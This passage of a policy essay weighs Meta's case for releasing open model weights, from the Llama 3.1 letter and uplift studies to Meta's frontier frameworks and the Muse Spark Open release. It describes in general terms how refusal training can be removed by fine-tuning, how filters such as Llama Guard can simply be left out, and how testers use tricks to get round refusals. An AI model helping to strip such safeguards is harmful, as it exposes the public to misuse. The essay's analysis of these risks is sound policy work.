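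They also expand the phishing example into a chain of tasks, from scanning social media to using stolen passwords. They argue that no single task is inherently malicious and that the harm comes from the attacker's code that joins them. This is convincing for scanning and writing, but much less so for using stolen passwords. They consider giving models more context, such as access to a user's personal data, but reject it because it would create new ways for that data to leak.

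On hacking, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restrictions would be counterproductive unless that changed. By September 2026 they thought it might change, and in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) they call cyberattack an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously. They admit they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at it, and they look for ways to shift the balance back towards defenders. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and that resilience, the most neglected defence, must become central.

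Resilience takes time to build. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls the time that remains a "defender's window". Lambert expects the surge in newly discovered software flaws to last a long time. If capable models will spread whatever any one developer does, society needs these defences anyway, but that doesn't settle when a particular model should be released. A government could accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about context and still ask a developer to hold back its weights for a few months while defenders patch their software.

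## Meta's case for open release, from Llama to Muse

Mark Zuckerberg thinks delaying a model's release can be dangerous. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026, he warned that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign laboratories get ahead, though he allowed that a longer wait might be safer when American companies were well in front. Kapoor and Narayanan ask how much harm a model adds and where society can best stop it, while Zuckerberg mainly asks who will hold power if only a few companies or governments have the best AI. He has defended open release for this reason since 2024, although Meta has changed its mind more than once about which models to release.

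### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg first set out the safety argument at length in July 2024, in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. It accompanied Llama 3.1, then the latest of Meta's open models. He distinguished intentional harm, or misuse, from unintentional harm, which nobody running the system wants, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. He counted most scenarios of runaway AI as unintentional harm.

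Zuckerberg argued that open models should cause less unintentional harm because outsiders can examine and improve them. According to TIME, he compared them with open-source software, which he said had historically been more secure for this reason. The comparison only partly works, because faults in a model are harder to fix. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can usually point to the faulty lines and offer a correction, but a model consists of billions of numbers, so fixing a fault means retraining it and hoping that the fault goes away without causing another.

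Zuckerberg judged misuse against the same baseline as the marginal-risk framework. Models learn from information that is already online, he wrote, so the first question is whether they help an attacker more than a search engine would. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new harms, but he expected governments and large institutions to keep them in check because they could run similar models on far more computers. He gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's systems catch attackers who have weaker ones.

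But Meta runs those networks, so it can see what every account does and delete accounts that break its rules. It has no such control over downloaded models, although the email providers and banks that criminals attack will see some of what the criminals do.

The letter's last safety argument concerned hostile states. Zuckerberg thought that keeping weights secret would not stop China from getting them, because spies are skilled and a model fits on a thumb drive. This may well be right, but it doesn't show that criminals would have got the model anyway, since a government that steals a model has little reason to share it with fraudsters.

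Zuckerberg's letter presents fine-tuning only as a benefit. He wrote that organisations have different needs and that open weights let them train a model on their own data. He did not discuss users who might train a model to stop refusing harmful requests or to get better at attacks.

### What Meta tested before releasing Llama 3.1

Meta published its test results, including two uplift studies, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it.

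In the hacking study, 62 volunteers from Meta attempted simulated attacks. Half had experience of this kind of work and half were novices. Everyone first tried one challenge using only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty using the internet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. This result is a little more reassuring because practice on the first challenge should have made the model look more useful than it was. But with only 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

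For the chemical and biological study, Meta recruited people with little or moderate relevant skill and put them in teams of two. Each team had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some teams had only the internet. Others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists then scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success. The scores did not differ significantly between teams with a model and those without, and Meta judged the risk from release to be low.

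Both studies include the comparison with the internet that Kapoor and colleagues found missing from the Llama 2 pathogen study, but they are less informative about enhancement. Although the biology teams had a model with added tools, the paper does not describe retraining a model for either study, whether to remove refusals or to improve performance on the task. Participants therefore seem to have used the models much as Meta released them. If a model refused some of their questions, the lack of uplift may partly reflect safeguards that a determined attacker would have removed.

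Meta also offered developers Llama Guard, a smaller model that filters requests and answers. It labels each user request and each answer from the main model as safe or as one of several listed hazards, and the surrounding software can then block the unsafe ones. In Meta's tests it reduced violations by about 65% on average but also increased refusals of harmless requests. The filter is useful to a company that doesn't want its Llama-based product to give customers offensive or dangerous answers. But Llama runs without Llama Guard, so someone who wants dangerous answers can leave it out. Zuckerberg's claim that Llama with its safety systems would probably be safer than closed models therefore applies only to people who choose to use those systems.

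### How Meta's rules treat modified models

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed the admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but found worrying omissions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, criticized the safeguards Meta listed as examples. They included filtering misuse and blocking users by country, neither of which a developer can impose on someone who has the weights.

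Meta replaced these rules in April 2026 with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which deals with enhancement directly. When Meta is considering an open release, its testers must assume an adversary who can retrain the model. They train the model in the dangerous field to estimate the most it could do, and may also remove its refusals. They give it agent software suited to the task and let it keep working until its performance stops improving. This is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It covers both kinds of enhancement, but only with the tools and methods available at the time of the test.

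The framework also partly addresses the problem of a rising baseline. Several of its cyber thresholds depend on whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or quicker than it would be without frontier AI, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that an equally dangerous one already exists.

Other changes loosened the rules. The first version ruled out releasing a model that reached "high" risk, while the second allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate". Meta also made the high rating easier to reach, however, since a model now has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe rather than be uniquely necessary for one. But a rule that relies on safeguards does not suit open weights well. In biology, Meta's illustrative standard is that a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous questions, and 40% of the time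 when testers use common tricks to get round its refusals. OpenAI's team cut refusals to nearly zero by retraining gpt-oss. If Meta applies its own assumption about retraining strictly, it should give refusals like these very little weight, and a model with high-risk biological knowledge would have almost no way to qualify for open release.

The framework is less useful after a model is released. Under it, Meta presumes that minor fine-tuning or added tools leave the risk rating unchanged, and the modified model must have at least equivalent safeguards. Meta can meet that safeguard requirement in its own products but can't make people who download the model meet it. Meta does promise to update its risk report after a major incident, which would help with the next release decision.

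### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg had not promised to release everything even in 2024. That year he said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In July 2025 he made this reservation more prominent, writing that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

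Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a proprietary model in April 2026, and Zuckerberg promised that open ones would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The first assessments found high chemical and biological risk, which Meta then addressed with several layers of safeguards, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant.

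On August 10, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion weights. ICT Business' *Meta CEO says superintelligence is essential for global economy* reports that Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

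Meta released the weights about nine weeks later, on October 15, as Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. It has 816 billion weights but can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, so anyone who can afford them can use it in complete privacy. Meta also pointed users to software for training it further.

Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), covers safety in a few sentences. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, found "strong safeguards" in the risk categories it measured, and concluded that the model met the requirements for release. It published detailed results in a model card and said a full evaluation report would be available soon.

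Meta did not explain in its announcement whether the model had qualified because it had little ability to do harm or because it refused harmful requests. If the original Muse Spark was high-risk in biology before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.2 probably contained at least as much dangerous knowledge, and extra refusal training would protect the public only until somebody removed it. Meta may have good evidence on this, since its April rules call for testing a retrained version. It assessed Muse Spark Open under a framework with a new name, apparently a successor to the April one. But it released the weights before publishing the full report, so outside readers' findings could not affect the release.

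Meta opens some models but still keeps its strongest closed, a policy much more cautious than its rhetoric. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that in September Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. Meta is also keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance.

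### More computing for the defenders

The 2026 essay returns to the 2024 idea that stronger actors will check weaker ones. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he says, systems would be safer than they are today, because people would use it to find and fix flaws. Defenders would have the same models as attackers, or in some cases better ones, and more computing power.

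Zuckerberg doesn't discuss users who retrain models here either, but his argument can cover them. If someone publishes a version of an open model that is better at finding software flaws, defenders can also download it and run it on more machines. His argument is therefore a more direct answer to added capability than the argument that models can't judge intentions, but it works less well against a criminal group that keeps its improved version to itself.

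The essay's main evidence on hacking is that companies dealing with security incidents, "like HuggingFace", had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. The incident, which Hall also describes, was real and partly supports the argument. But Hugging Face used the open model to investigate malicious code, not to patch vulnerabilities. It chose an open model because closed models had refused, and their developers could fix that by giving vetted defenders a version that refuses less. Meta's own April framework proposes special access for defenders such as major software providers.

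The larger difficulty is the time it takes to install patches. With more computing, defenders can find a flaw and write the patch faster, but thousands of organisations then have to install it, and some run old equipment that they can't easily switch off. An attacker can study the patch to find out what was wrong and go after those who are slow. Zuckerberg's thought experiment also compares only one owner with universal access, so it tells us little about the case that governments and developers actually argue about, in which defenders get a model some months before everyone else.

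He does accept that critical systems need a head start. He proposes that developers give the government copies of a model while it is still in training, along with engineers to help find and fix weaknesses. The advantage is that this would not delay the public release. But testing a half-trained model may not reveal everything the finished one can do, let alone what users will later add to it. And the help would go to critical infrastructure first, so a small clinic or a volunteer programmer would still have no time to prepare before the release.

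### Waiting for harm in biology

Zuckerberg is more tentative about biology. He calls for humility because there are few precedents for judging the danger. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants developers to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

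The physical controls are sensible whatever one thinks of open weights, and much of the academic case for downstream defence rests on similar measures. But they have little to do with who has more computing power. Defenders with a thousand times more computing power than a terrorist can design a vaccine sooner, but they still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate people. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until that December.

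Zuckerberg adds that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". But after an open release, a new strategy would apply only to future models. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Meta's own framework, which counts an outcome as catastrophic only if its damage is immediate or cannot feasibly be remedied. Meta puts the spread of biological weapons in that category, so the first example of such harm may itself be a catastrophe.

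Past restraint is also weaker evidence than it looks. Few people have wanted to make such weapons, and fewer have known how. If a model supplies that knowledge, we can't use the historical record to estimate how many of those who want to make them would succeed.

### The danger of concentrated control

Zuckerberg's best reply is that keeping models closed has its own dangers. If only a handful of companies had the most capable AI, they could gain enormous economic and political power, and a government that controlled them could use AI to watch or coerce its citizens. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. People who worry about catastrophe should take this seriously, because a well-enforced ban on open weights would leave everyone dependent on the good behaviour of a few organisations.

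Much of this, however, is an argument for wide access, which doesn't always require publishing weights. Meta plans to offer free versions of its closed products to billions of people. With open weights, though, nobody can take the model away. The company can't raise the price or change how the model answers political questions, and a government can't order the company to cut off a dissident. This permanence protects users from whoever controls the model, but it also makes a dangerous release hard to correct. I don't expect any test of a model to settle how to weigh that protection against the risk, because the answer depends partly on whether one fears misuse by many people more than abuse by a few.

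Zuckerberg needs governments and large companies to have far more computing power than individuals so that they can keep criminals in check, but he also wants the balance of power to favour individuals so as to prevent tyranny. He can reconcile these aims as democracies do with the police, who are stronger than any citizen but answer to the law. But then much of the protection against tyranny comes from courts and elections, and only part from publishing weights. Publishing weights also does not spread computing power. Zuckerberg worries that one self-improving system could use its computers so much more effectively that it became more powerful than everyone else combined, and an open model released a year earlier would be little defence against that.

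Meta also has money at stake. Zuckerberg has said that releasing Llama doesn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models, and he has suggested that those companies' safety warnings reflect their business interests. His own case for openness is open to the same suspicion. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that the renewed commitment to openness may be an attempt to regain momentum. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that the essay uses "balance of power" 23 times but never uses the word "advertising", the business that earns Meta most of its money. An assistant that knows a person's goals, health and finances could be very valuable to an advertising company, even if Meta keeps its promise of a fully private mode.

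Zuckerberg has offered one check on his own power, which is that Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This could matter more for open models than for closed ones, since the directors would have to act before the weights were released. But Zuckerberg controls the company, and the directors' independence will be hard to judge until they have had to refuse him something.
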